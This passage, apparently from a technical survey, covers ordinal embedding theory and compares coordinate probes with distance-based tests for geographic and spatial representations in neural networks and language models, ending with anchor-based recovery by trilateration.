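1. Equal distances stay equal. If Y and Z are equally far from X, moving Z slightly outwards makes it farther from X than Y is, so its image must be at least as far from X's image as Y's is. Shrinking the movement to nothing, and then exchanging Y and Z, shows that the two images are equally far away.
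2. Equilateral triangles therefore stay equilateral.
3. Midpoints stay midpoints. Given two points X and Y, draw two equilateral triangles on opposite sides of a shared edge, with X and Y as the outer corners. Their images are also equilateral triangles with a shared edge. A plane has only two places for the outer corner, one on each side, so the images of X and Y mirror each other. The midpoint of X and Y is equally far from both ends of the edge and equally far from X and Y. Its image has the same properties, which puts it halfway between the two images.
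4. A continuous map that keeps midpoints also keeps straight lines and the proportions along them. If it keeps equal distances equal as well, it is a similarity transformation.

The theorem describes a limit, so its practical value depends on how quickly the error shrinks. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, answered this almost completely for points on a line. Their proof halves the line repeatedly. The first town past the midpoint of the road is closer to the far end than to the near end, so a layout that keeps the triplets must also put it in the second half. The same reasoning applies to each half, then to each quarter, and so on. Each halving adds a small error, and the total is at most

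2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2)

where the road has length 1, both ends have a town, and no point on the road is more than α from one. For a road of 100 kilometres, the bound gives these figures:

| Largest gap between towns | Largest possible error in a town's position |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 9.1 km |
| 100 m | 1.2 km |
| 10 m | 160 m |

No method could do much better in the worst case. Ellenberg and Jain used a construction from number theory to build dense sets in which no point is exactly midway between two others. Every triplet comparison then has some slack, and the points can move by nearly as much as the bound allows without changing any comparison.

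In more dimensions, Arias-Castro proved that the error from a full ranking is at most proportional to the largest gap in the sample. For triplets, the proven bound is weaker, proportional to the square root of that gap. For n random items the gap shrinks like (log n/n)^(1/d), which for 39,585 items is 0.0003 on a line, 0.016 in a plane and 0.44 in ten dimensions. A ranking of tens of thousands of places can therefore fix a flat map fairly well, but the bound guarantees very little about a ten-dimensional layout.

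It is also unnecessary to compare all of the about 31 trillion triplets among 39,585 places. Arias-Castro showed that ranking each item's distances to a set of landmarks is enough, provided the landmarks become dense. A hundred landmarks would need about 196 million comparisons.

### Gaps, islands and circles

The density of points matters more on a line than elsewhere. Ellenberg and Jain take two clusters, one near 0 and the other near 1, and move the second 1,000 units away. Every triplet comparison and the full distance ranking stay the same, because the distances between the clusters were already longer than those inside them and all grow by the same amount. Ellenberg and Jain compare this to asking people about a list of colours and animals. The answers would show that red is closer to blue than to a bird, but nobody should expect them to show how many times closer.

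In a plane, the clusters are less free to move apart. Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that if the items fill even one small disc, a layout that keeps all triplets must be a similarity transformation everywhere, including on separate islands. Their proof compares an outlying point with two small discs that aren't in line with it, so it needs at least two dimensions. In practice, the islands would probably still be poorly fixed, because the order of distances from a faraway point to the towns on an island depends almost entirely on direction. Only a few close comparisons help determine how far away the island is.

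The flat theorem doesn't cover curved targets, such as those for dates and places on a globe. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, proved a version for points on a sphere of radius 1. If both layouts lie on the same sphere, complete triplets determine the layout up to rotation and reflection in the limit, unless the second layout puts every item at a single point. On an ordinary globe, the items only need to fill some patch densely, such as one country.

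A distance ranking fixes the layout of points on a circle only if they cover more than half the circumference. Halving the angles of points on a semicircle squeezes them into a quarter circle without changing any triplet comparison. The ranking of distances among dates from January to June could therefore leave their spread around the year unsettled, whereas a ranking of dates from the whole year would fix it.

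### Both layouts must have the same dimension

The condition that matters most for neural networks is that the second layout has no more dimensions than the first. A map has two dimensions, while activation vectors have thousands, and the third step of the proof fails when the second layout has extra dimensions. In three-dimensional space, one triangle can swing about the shared edge like a door on its hinges, so the images of X and Y no longer have to mirror each other.

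A bent road shows what can go wrong. Suppose a network bends the 7-kilometre road into a semicircle of radius 1. Two towns d kilometres apart on the road are then

a(d) = 2 sin(πd/14)

apart in a straight line. This increases all the way from 0 to 7 kilometres, so the ranking is perfect, and it would stay perfect if a million more towns were added. But A–D is only 4.5 times as long as A–B, instead of 7 times. More data will never turn the semicircle into a straight road.

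Mathematicians have described every curve of this kind. Tingley (1985), in *Metric Transformations of the Real Line*, reports a result of von Neumann and Schoenberg from 1938 on continuous maps from a line into flat space for which the new distance depends only on the old one. In finitely many dimensions, every such curve combines rotations with steady movement in a straight line:

f(t) = (A₁ cos k₁t, A₁ sin k₁t, …, A_m cos k_m t, A_m sin k_m t, ct)

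A helix has one rotation and a straight part, and a circle has only the rotation. Tingley showed that the description also holds for a finite stretch of line. Any of these curves preserves the ranking of distances if a(d) keeps increasing over the length of the road.

Von Neumann and Schoenberg also showed that flat spaces of two or more dimensions are more rigid. A continuous map of this kind from such a space into finitely many dimensions must be a similarity transformation or collapse everything to a point. This result applies to an entire infinite plane, but a researcher has a finite list of places, so a network with a perfect distance ranking need not contain a scale model. Any distance ranking of n items fits into n − 1 dimensions, so vectors with 4,096 entries can hold every possible ranking of up to 4,097 places. For longer lists, a saturating kernel can come arbitrarily close to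 a perfect ranking if there are enough dimensions.

The relevant dimension is that of the flat space the activations span. A semicircle is one-dimensional as a curve, but it spans a plane, so the theorem for a line doesn't apply. If the activations for a set of densely spaced towns lay in a flat two-dimensional sheet, a correct ranking of the distances between them would make that sheet close to a scale model. Classical multidimensional scaling can test whether the activations lie in such a sheet, because it would then find only two eigenvalues much above zero from the table of activation distances.

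The theorem does justify rebuilding a low-dimensional layout from the ranking. A researcher discards the sizes of the activation distances, keeps their order, and looks for points in one dimension (for a road) or two (for a country) whose distances have the same order. If the order is correct and the places are dense, the result must be close to a scale model, even though the activations themselves are not one. Known positions can then determine its rotation, shift and scale.

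In this procedure, the researcher chooses the dimension. For the bent road, an ordinal embedding in one dimension would recover the straight road. In two dimensions, the semicircle and a straight line would both fit the ranking perfectly. A researcher who followed Shepard's practice of looking for the fewest dimensions that work would choose the line. This preference for simple layouts is sensible, but it does not follow from the theorem.

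Le Gouic (2019), in *Recovering metric from full ordinal information*, replaces the condition on dimension with one on the distances. A space is geodesic if it is complete and any two points have a midpoint, half the total distance from each. Le Gouic proved that if a map from one geodesic space onto another keeps the full ranking of distances, including ties, the distances in the two spaces agree up to a single scale factor. The proof shows that the map sends midpoints to midpoints, extends this to all fractions of a path by repeated halving, and then compares paths to show that they share a scale factor.

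On-manifold distances satisfy the condition, but straight-line distances on the semicircle don't, because the point halfway along a chord isn't on the curve. If the towns were dense and the distances along a network's own curve kept the full ranking of road distances, they would have to match the road distances up to scale, in any number of dimensions. Ordinal preservation is therefore a much stricter standard for on-manifold distances than for straight-line ones.

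Le Gouic's result also includes a loose guarantee for finite samples. It guarantees errors in the recovered distances below about 10% of the largest distance only if every point of the space has a sampled item within about 0.015% of that largest distance. A map of a country would need millions of sampled places to meet this condition.

### Recovering distances from neighbour lists

Even lists of nearest neighbours, with no distances and no order within each list, can be enough to recover distances. If each item is linked to its k nearest neighbours and every link has the same weight, the obvious way to measure the distance between two items is to count the links on the shortest route between them.

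This gives the wrong answer, however much data there is. Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012), in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, proved that the link count, suitably rescaled, converges to

∫ p(x)^(1/d) ds

along the route that makes this total smallest, where p is the density of items and d the dimension. Links are short where items are crowded, so crossing a crowded area takes more of them. In a plane, a region with four times the density seems twice as wide. On a road, the formula gives the share of towns that lie between two places, which may have little to do with kilometres. The shortest routes also make large detours through sparse areas. Isomap avoids this bias when it gives each link its actual length.

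Hashimoto, Sun and Jaakkola (2014), in *Metric recovery from directed unweighted graphs*, found a way to correct the bias using only the graph. The difficulty is that every item has exactly k outgoing links, so counting them reveals nothing about density. Their solution is a random walk that repeatedly follows a link from the current item to one of its k neighbours. The walk drifts towards crowded areas, and the share of time π(x) that it spends at an item reveals the local length of a link:

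link length at x ∝ π(x)^(−1/(d+2))

In a plane, if the walk visits one item 16 times as often as another, the first item's links are half as long as the second's. Adding up these lengths along a route gives an estimate of its real length, up to a common scale factor.

The method requires a known d, a density that varies smoothly over a connected region, and a k that grows faster than n^(2/(d+2)) (log n)^(d/(d+2)). For 39,585 places in a plane, that expression is about 650, far more than the ten neighbours that studies of networks often use. But Hashimoto and colleagues got good results in experiments with k as low as about log n, which would be around 11 here.

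If a network kept every place's list of neighbours exactly, a researcher could recover approximate relative geographic distances from those lists, even if the activation distances were badly distorted. *Local Ordinal Embedding* (Terada and Luxburg, 2014) makes a similar claim for an algorithm that places the points directly. Arias-Castro thought the argument for that claim appeared incomplete, and proved consistency using both the lists and all the comparisons among each item's neighbours. That proof also needs k, the number of neighbours in each list, to be well above about 650 for this many places.

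### Why approximate scores can reverse the hierarchy

All these results assume that the comparisons are correct, and no trained network will get every one right. Ellenberg and Jain proved that if each of n items moves a random distance whose upper limit is at least 1/n of the region's width, the probability that no triplet comparison changes shrinks exponentially as n grows. This happens because almost every item has two others at nearly the same distance from it, and a tiny movement is enough to reverse their order. For 30,000 places in a country 4,500 kilometres across, 1/n of the width is 150 metres.

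*Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* studies noisy comparisons but assumes that noise reverses each one independently. A network's errors are not independent, because many comparisons share an item.

One implication still holds approximately, in that a layout with nearly exact distances correctly orders any two target distances that differ by a large enough factor. *Ordinal Embeddings of Minimum Relaxation* (Alon, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2005) defines the relaxation of a layout as the largest ratio between two target distances whose order it reverses. The layout with towns at 0, 1, 3 and 5.5 reverses only the target distances 3 and 4, so its relaxation is 1.33. Relaxation can never exceed distortion, which is 1.6 here, so the layout can't reverse the order of two target distances if one is more than 1.6 times the other.

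Nearest neighbours depend on fine comparisons, and these have no such protection. Suppose 1,000 towns form ten clusters of 100, each 10 kilometres wide. The clusters are hundreds of kilometres apart, and no two pairs of clusters are separated by nearly the same distance. One network puts every cluster in the right place but shuffles the towns inside it. Another keeps each cluster intact but rearranges the clusters at random. The expected scores are roughly as follows:

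| | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | Triplet index | Quadruplet index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns shuffled within clusters | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Clusters rearranged | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Expected by chance | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first network scores almost perfectly on the ranking of distances, the stricter standard, but badly on neighbours, the weaker one. This doesn't contradict the exact results. A perfect triplet index would guarantee perfect neighbours, but an index of 0.95 allows some errors, and here they all fall on the comparisons that determine which towns are nearest. Soares and colleagues show that the triplet index is a lower bound on a weighted average of neighbour overlap across values of k. This average covers hundreds of values of k, so it can be high even if the overlap at k = 10 is poor. In the first network, the overlap reaches 1 at k = 99, where each town's neighbours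 are the rest of its cluster.

The kind of error determines which distance comparisons fail first. If a network's layout is roughly to scale but each place is slightly out of position, the errors matter most for close neighbours, whose distances differ by very little. If activation distances instead level off as real distances grow, small errors change the ranking of distant pairs first, so the layout could preserve most neighbours even if many long-range comparisons are wrong.

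## When coordinate probes and distances disagree

A coordinate probe can use only a small part of the activation space, while a distance depends on all of it, so the two tests can give opposite results for the same network. Each test can pass or fail, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Distances match the target | Distances do not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe succeeds** | A small language model after training on distances and directions between invented places | A network trained on routes through Manhattan |
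| **Probe fails** | No clear case in a trained network, but possible if, for example, every room has its own compass | The same small language model before that training |

The two cases in which the tests agree come from Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* They scattered 1,024 places with meaningless names over a simulated map, 100 kilometres on each side, and trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, on sentences giving the distance and compass bearing from one place to another. Their probe was a small neural network, fitted on 90% of the places and scored on the rest.

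Before the model trained on distances between pairs of places, the coordinate probe's R² was −0.01 for east–west position and −0.10 for north–south. Its average error was 39 kilometres, compared with about 38 for always guessing the middle of the map. After the model had trained on 80% of the pairs, both R² values rounded to 1.00 and the average error fell to 1.2 kilometres. Distances between the activation vectors also correlated strongly with distances on the map, and the angles formed by three activation vectors correlated strongly with the matching angles on the map. But high correlations don't establish that the activations preserve the map's distances, and the model had read the exact distances for most pairs. The result mainly shows that a language model can store a map, and is weaker evidence that training on ordinary text would produce one.

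A linear probe normally can't fail if the distances are exact. Activations that exactly preserve the distances on a flat map are a scale model of it, and a linear probe can undo any rotation, shift or rescaling, so it must succeed once it has enough places to learn from. If a linear probe fails on a network whose distances look good, the layout may be curved, the coordinates may not suit the target, each context may have its own frame of reference, or the probe may have had too little data. A successful probe doesn't guarantee exact distances, as the towns with harbours showed.

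### An early side-by-side test

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, ran both kinds of test on the same models. They put the names of 3,527 cities into short sentences such as "He lives in X", averaged each name's activations over the last four layers, and used a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. For a chance baseline, they shuffled the coordinates ten times and refitted the probe. They scored the real probe by the share of the shuffled probe's error that it removed. For the relational test, they compared the average cosine similarity between cities in the same country with that between cities in different countries.

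| Model | Error removed by linear probe | Similarity, same country | Similarity, different countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| BERT base | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| BERT large | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The tests rank the models differently. RoBERTa large does slightly better than BERT base on the probe, but its similarities barely differ between pairs of cities in the same country and pairs in different countries. Some of this may have little to do with geography, because Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few dimensions dominate cosine similarity in these families of models. That would push all the similarities towards 1 and shrink the differences between them.

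All the probes were inaccurate, with average errors of roughly 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. Liétard and colleagues took this as a sign that the models' layouts don't have the same shape as physical geography, because they held that a linear probe tests for this. But a linear probe can succeed on a layout with the wrong shape. It can also fail on an accurate globe, because latitude and longitude are not linear functions of position on a globe.

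### Curved encodings

Mild curvature barely hurts a linear probe. If places lie evenly along a semicircle in activation space, a linear probe for their position along the road still has an R² of 0.99. A linear probe does much worse on a code that repeats.

Suppose a ring road is 21 kilometres long, and a network encodes each place as the positions of two clock hands. One hand goes round every 3 kilometres and the other every 7. No two places have the same pair of hand positions, and distances along the curve of activations match distances along the road exactly. If the places are 100 metres apart, each also keeps its six nearest neighbours. Yet a linear probe for east–west and north–south position has an R² of 0, because those coordinates complete one cycle around the ring while the hands complete seven and three, and waves with different numbers of cycles are uncorrelated.

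The usual diagnostic is to fit a nonlinear probe to the same items and compare the held-out scores. A much better score for the nonlinear probe suggests a curved encoding. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text drawing of a grid and asked it to steer an agent to a goal. Their probes took an activation vector from the end of the prompt and the x and y coordinates of one cell, and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding outside the grid. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a small neural network 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues concluded that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly.

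The comparison doesn't support that conclusion very well, because the linear probe would have done badly however the model stored the positions. Its score for each label has the form

w · h + ux + vy + b

where h is the activation vector. Nothing in this formula combines h with the cell's coordinates. For any two labels, a change in h can only slide a straight dividing line across the grid without turning it. Each label therefore gets a single patch of the grid with no dents or holes. Such a probe can't even describe an empty grid with the agent in the middle, since the open cells would have to surround the agent. A neural network can compare x and y with a position stored in h, so it could have won even if the position was stored linearly.

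The probes can be compared more fairly on the distance from the agent to the goal, which doesn't involve a queried cell. The linear probe had an R² of 0.42 before the model reasoned about its move and 0.47 afterwards, while the neural network had 0.40 and 0.36. But the neural network had slightly smaller average errors, so neither probe was clearly better. The obvious test for position is a linear regression that predicts the agent's row and column directly from h.

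Another sign of curvature is a linear readout that works over short stretches but not over long ones. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtract the embeddings of a few early items from those of a few late ones to get an axis, then rank all the other items by their cosine similarity to it. With daily averages of world news from 2020 to 2025, an axis drawn from dates close to the target period ordered that period better than an axis spanning a much longer one. The axes also failed to extend reliably to dates outside the range used to define them. A curved timeline would behave this way. Feuerstein and colleagues attribute the result to changing news topics, which is compatible with curvature because new topics could change the curve's direction.

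### Badly chosen coordinates

Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees at the date line. Two places half a degree on either side of it are neighbours, but their longitudes differ by 359 degrees. A probe for longitude has to reproduce this jump, even if the network's geometry has no break there.

Suppose a network represents longitude as a perfect circle and the places are spread evenly around it. The best linear prediction of longitude in degrees is then about 115 × sin(longitude), with an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. It puts Fiji, at 178° E, at about 4° E, the longitude of Brussels. A probe that predicts the sine and cosine of longitude instead makes no errors. Numbering the days of the year from 1 to 365 creates the same problem. To diagnose it, a researcher can plot the errors against the coordinate, check whether they are concentrated where the numbering jumps, and refit the probe with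 coordinates that have no jump.

Feuerstein and colleagues looked for this loop in Google's text-embedding-004 model. They divided populated places into three arcs, from Manhattan east to Budapest, from Budapest to Tokyo, and from Tokyo across the date line to Manhattan. With a separate axis for each arc, Kendall's τ was 0.79, 0.45 and 0.85, so the order was best on the arc that crosses the date line. An axis that only separated Asia and Oceania from the Americas would give a τ of about 0.5, assuming two groups of equal size with a random order inside each, so this axis also captures some of the order within the groups. Three separately drawn axes can't show that the arcs join into one circle, and the weak middle arc is a reason for doubt. A single probe for the sine and cosine of longitude would be a better test.

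On a globe, the natural choice is three-dimensional coordinates:

x = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude)

y = cos(latitude) × sin(longitude)

z = sin(latitude)

Coordinates in x, y and z have no break at the date line and avoid the problem of all longitudes meeting at the poles. The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024) describes a linear probe for these coordinates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using Gurnee and Tegmark's world places. The average error on held-out places was 535 miles (861 kilometres), measured in a straight line through the Earth. That is reasonably accurate, although the test left out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't name their country. The post gives no comparable error for latitude and longitude, so it doesn't show that the model's layout is closer to a globe than to a flat atlas. A researcher could test this by fitting both probes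 on the same places and converting both sets of errors into kilometres.

### A separate frame for each context

A network may represent every layout correctly without a common origin or orientation. Suppose it encodes thousands of rooms, each as an exact scale model, and the labels for each room use axes turned to a random angle. The same activation vector then corresponds to "one metre north" in one room and "one metre west" in another. A single linear probe cannot fit both, and with enough rooms its best option is to predict the centre every time. Its R² approaches 0, although all the distances are exact.

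Duan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RePT*, offer the nearest real example. They trained a network on photographs of indoor scenes in the following way:

1. The network receives 12 photographs of one scene.
2. Duan and colleagues choose two physical points, A and B, and show the network where A appears in one photograph and B in another. The network computes a vector h for each point and subtracts them, giving a relation q = h(B) − h(A) with 16 entries.
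3. They show it A in a further photograph, and it has to predict where B appears in yet another one.

The network never has to predict depth, camera position or three-dimensional coordinates. Duan and colleagues used depth and camera data to find matching points for training, but a version that tracked points in ordinary colour images gave similar results.

Since q is a difference, its length is the activation distance between A and B. Adding the same vector to every h in a scene would leave every q unchanged, so the training task determines the displacements between points but not their absolute positions. The dataset also defines the axes of each scene separately. A single absolute probe would therefore have no consistent target, and Duan and colleagues instead look for one linear map W that works for all scenes once each has its own rotation R:

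minimise Σ ‖Q W Rᵀ − D‖², summed over scenes

For each scene, Q contains the relations and D contains the true displacements in metres. The researchers fitted W on 16 scenes and applied it to 39 others, repeating this for 300 random splits of the scenes. None of these scenes was used to train the network.

| Readout | Correlation of lengths | Correlation of angles | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | Average error |
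|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw relations) | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.26 | – |
| A separate linear map for each scene | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.51 m |
| One map for 16 scenes, with a rotation for each | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.86 m |
| The same map on 39 new scenes, with a rotation for each | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.90 m |

Only the top row tests the network's own distances, and these match the true ones only roughly. They level off at long range, and about three-quarters of each list of ten nearest neighbours is wrong. The other rows are probe scores. Duan and colleagues used true displacements to fit a linear map from 16 dimensions to 3, and such a map can discard 13 dimensions and stretch the rest. Still, the small drop between the last two rows is good evidence that the scenes share a code, because the map fitted on 16 scenes works almost as well on new ones when only the rotation is changed.

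Neighbour overlap stays below one half even with a separate map for each scene and a length correlation of 0.86. Errors of half a metre matter little for points on opposite sides of a room, but they easily change which points are closest.

A researcher can test for separate frames by comparing the score of a single absolute probe with scores based on lengths and angles, which a rotation doesn't change. If lengths and angles match well within each context but the absolute probe fails, separate frames are the likely cause. Fitting only a rotation for each context is a stricter check than fitting a new probe, because a rotation in three dimensions has 3 adjustable numbers and a map from 16 dimensions to 3 has 48.

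### Too few training points, or no position at all

A linear probe trained on vectors with 4,096 entries from only a few hundred places can fit chance patterns and do badly on new places. This may explain why the linear probe of Liétard and colleagues, who had only 249 countries and territories, removed a smaller share of the error for countries than for cities in all six models. But the targets also differ, because a country's location is the centre of a large area.

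Refitting the probe on half the data tests whether it has too few places to learn from. If the held-out score is much lower with half the data than with all of it, adding more places would probably raise the score further. Reducing the activations to a few hundred principal components also helps, because it leaves fewer weights to fit. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found that reducing them to 300 components lowered the R² for world places in Llama-2-7B by only 0.01 to 0.02. A distance comparison has no weights to fit, so it can reveal a layout with far fewer items than a probe needs.

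If the position is absent, neither more data nor a nonlinear probe will recover it. Xia and colleagues' model before training is a clear case, since it had never seen the invented names. The probe's failure there is convincing partly because the same probe worked perfectly on the same places after training. A failed probe is hard to interpret without a positive control of this kind.

*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for photographs, using linear probes for latitude and longitude fitted on the activations of many vision models. The average R² was mostly below 0.3 for models trained only on images. It was above 0.4 for the larger models trained on both images and text, and reached 0.8 for landmarks and street scenes. All the models were probed with the same photographs and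 method, so too few photographs or a bad choice of coordinates can't fully explain the low scores. In the image-only models, location is either weakly represented or stored in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The location can also be missing from one vector but present elsewhere in the network. When Gemma 3 received a photograph with no text, R² fell through the later layers and sometimes became negative. The decline was much smaller when Locatelli and colleagues added a request for the latitude and longitude. In Qwen2.5, the request raised R² for landmarks to as much as 0.88. Researchers should try other layers, tokens and prompts before concluding that a network doesn't represent location.

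### Why a successful probe is also weak evidence

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consists of an origin, a destination and a series of turns, with no coordinates. Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each intersection and fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude on 80% of the intersections. On the remaining 20%, R² was 0.988 for both.

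They then did the same with an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Its R² was still 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude, probably because training routes are short, typically starting nine moves from their goal. Nearby intersections therefore share many origins and destinations, so their average vectors are similar even if the network turns each token into arbitrary numbers. Training accounts for about 97% of the variance that the random copy leaves unexplained, so the original result still holds. But without this control, an R² of 0.5 would have looked like evidence of a crude map.

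We can learn little about distances even from the score of 0.988. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 clusters by their activation vectors and compared these with two other groupings, using a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Agreement was 0.57 with groups of intersections that allow the same legal moves, and only 0.19 with clusters based on location. Two distant corners with the same legal moves can therefore be close in the network. Location has a weaker effect. Among intersections with the same legal moves, the average cosine similarity was 0.29 for the closest fifth of pairs and 0.21 for the farthest fifth.

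Barenholtz raises a similar problem for language models. He represented each of Gurnee and Tegmark's world places by averaging fixed embeddings of the words in its name, which don't depend on context. Linear probes on these averages had an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. With fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which already distinguish places that share a name, R² rose to 0.79. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.9 on the same places, and its median error was 758 kilometres instead of 2,448. The language model adds precision, but probes on fixed vectors achieve most of its R².

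Predicting each place's coordinates as the average for its country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A network with only a yes-or-no feature for each country could therefore beat Llama-2-7B's probe score, even though its distances might reflect only whether two places are in the same country.

A better test is whether the probe orders places correctly within a country. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation between predicted and true positions within countries was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. The probe may be partly responsible for these low values. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, a new probe on the remainder reached 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Most of an ordinary probe's score comes from getting the country right, so it can miss local detail that the activations contain.

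When Barenholtz held out a whole continent, an even harder test, every representation had a negative R², including Llama-2-7B's. If the activations contained a flat scale model of latitude and longitude, a probe fitted on the other continents would also work on the missing one. A globe-shaped layout could fail this test too, because latitude and longitude are nonlinear functions of x, y and z. Repeating the test with three-dimensional coordinates would help to show whether such a layout explains the failure.

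A probe can also have a high R² when neighbourhoods are badly scrambled. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined another network from Vafa and colleagues, trained to predict the motion of planets. The network divides each 100-astronomical-unit axis into 7,000 bins and learns a separate vector for each bin. A linear probe on these vectors had an R² of about 0.86, but when Liu and colleagues passed a circular orbit through it, the orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. The quadrants were in the right places, but the order within them was largely lost. On this scale, an R² of 0.86 corresponds to a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, or roughly 750 bins.

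## Recovering coordinates from relations with anchor points

If a network's distances are right but no probe can read out coordinates, a researcher can still recover positions with a few anchors, which are places with known coordinates. *Learning Effects in Concept Association* (2026) illustrates the task with an example that involves no network, in which a scaling program turned a table of straight-line distances between 20 Brazilian state capitals into a recognisable map of Brazil. But a map recovered this way almost never fits the real one without resizing and rotation.

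### What the distances leave open

Even exact distances settle a layout only up to a shift, rotation, reflection and change of scale. In a plane, these freedoms amount to four numbers and one yes-or-no choice. If (u, v) is a place's position in the network's layout, its position in the world is

x = a·u − b·v + s

y = b·u + a·v + t

Here a and b together set the rotation and scale, and s and t set the shift. A reflected layout requires flipping the sign of v first.

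Relations drawn from text leave the same freedoms open. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that they can't be used to tell latitude from longitude, or a correct map from one with north and south reversed.

Each anchor in a plane supplies two known coordinates. One anchor fixes the layout's position, but the layout can still rotate around that anchor, change scale or flip. A second anchor fixes the rotation and scale, leaving only a possible reflection across the line through the two anchors. A third anchor off that line determines which mirror image is correct.

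For example, suppose three anchors have true positions (0,0), (4,0) and (0,3), and a network's layout puts them at (1,1), (1,3) and (2.5,1), with a fourth place at (2,1.5). If the researcher aligns only the first two anchors and assumes no reflection, the fourth place lands at (1,−2). The third anchor lands at (0,−3) instead of (0,3), which shows that the layout is mirrored. After flipping it, the researcher gets the fourth place's correct position, (1,2).

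In d dimensions, the alignment needs d + 1 anchors that don't all lie in a common lower-dimensional plane. A flat map needs three anchors that aren't on one line, and a globe-shaped layout needs four that aren't in one plane. Arias-Castro notes that two similarity transformations that agree on d + 1 such points agree everywhere. This is because every other point is a weighted average of those points, with weights that add up to 1 (and can be negative), and a similarity transformation preserves the weights. The point (1,2), for example, is 1/12 of (0,0) plus 1/4 of (4,0) plus 2/3 of (0,3). If the anchors on a flat map all lie on one line, adding more on that line doesn't determine the reflection, so even with a hundred towns along a straight coast as anchors, we couldn't tell which side the sea is on.

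### Trilateration

If the distances from a place to the anchors are already in kilometres, the researcher can compute its position directly. This is trilateration. (Triangulation uses angles.) Let p₀ and pᵢ be the positions of two anchors, and s₀ and sᵢ the squared distances from the unknown point x:

|x|² − 2x·p₀ + |p₀|² = s₀

|x|² − 2x·pᵢ + |pᵢ|² = sᵢ

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes |x|², the only term that isn't linear in x:

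2x·(pᵢ − p₀) = s₀ − sᵢ + |pᵢ|² − |p₀|²

With d + 1 anchors there are d of these linear equations, enough to solve for d coordinates.

Take the same anchors, (0,0), (4,0) and (0,3), and squared distances of 5, 13 and 2:

x² + y² = 5

(x − 4)² + y² = 13

x² + (y − 3)² = 2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 8x − 16 = −8, so x = 1. Subtracting the third from the first gives 6y − 9 = 3, so y = 2. These values satisfy the first equation, since 1 + 4 = 5.

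With only the first two anchors, x is still 1, but the first equation gives y² = 4, so the place could be at (1,2) or its mirror image, (1,−2).

With more anchors than necessary, the equations usually contradict one another slightly, and the researcher looks for the best compromise. Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier (2018), in *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration*, study a method by de Silva and Tenenbaum that does this in one step:

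position = ½ Y⁺(ā − s)

Y holds the anchors' coordinates measured from their centre, and its pseudo-inverse Y⁺ gives the least-squares solution. The vector s holds the squared distances from the new place to the anchors, and ā holds each anchor's average squared distance to all the anchors, including itself.

### When only the order of distances is right

Now suppose that the network preserves the ranking of distances but replaces each one with its square root. The squared distances become 2.24, 3.61 and 1.41, and the same calculation gives

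x = (2.24 − 3.61 + 16)/8 = 1.83

y = (2.24 − 1.41 + 9)/6 = 1.64

The recovered point is 0.9 away from the true position, although every distance is in the right order. The check fails because this point is 2.45 from the first anchor and the supplied distance was 1.50. The two anchors that are 4 apart in the world are 2 apart in the network, so a researcher might double all the distances. This gives (1.32, 2.05), which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

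One remedy is a calibration curve. The researcher knows that the true distances between the anchors are 3, 4 and 5, and can measure the corresponding activation distances as 1.73, 2 and 2.24. A curve through these pairs converts activation distances into true ones, in this example by squaring them. Ten anchors would supply 45 pairs. Some anchors should be close together, because the curve is unreliable outside the range of distances they cover. Here, two of the three distances to the unknown place are shorter than 3, so the curve has to be extended below that range.

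Calibration works poorly where activation distances level off. For US states, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* uses a theoretical co-occurrence of 10 exp(−d/20), with d roughly in degrees of latitude and both constants chosen by eye. If activation distances followed that curve exactly, a 1% error in one of them would cause the following errors after conversion:

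| True distance | Error after conversion |
|---|---|
| 5 degrees (about 560 km) | 13 km |
| 20 degrees (about 2,200 km) | 76 km |
| 40 degrees (about 4,400 km) | 280 km |

The other remedy, if the places are dense, is to compute a two-dimensional ordinal embedding and then align it on three or more anchors.

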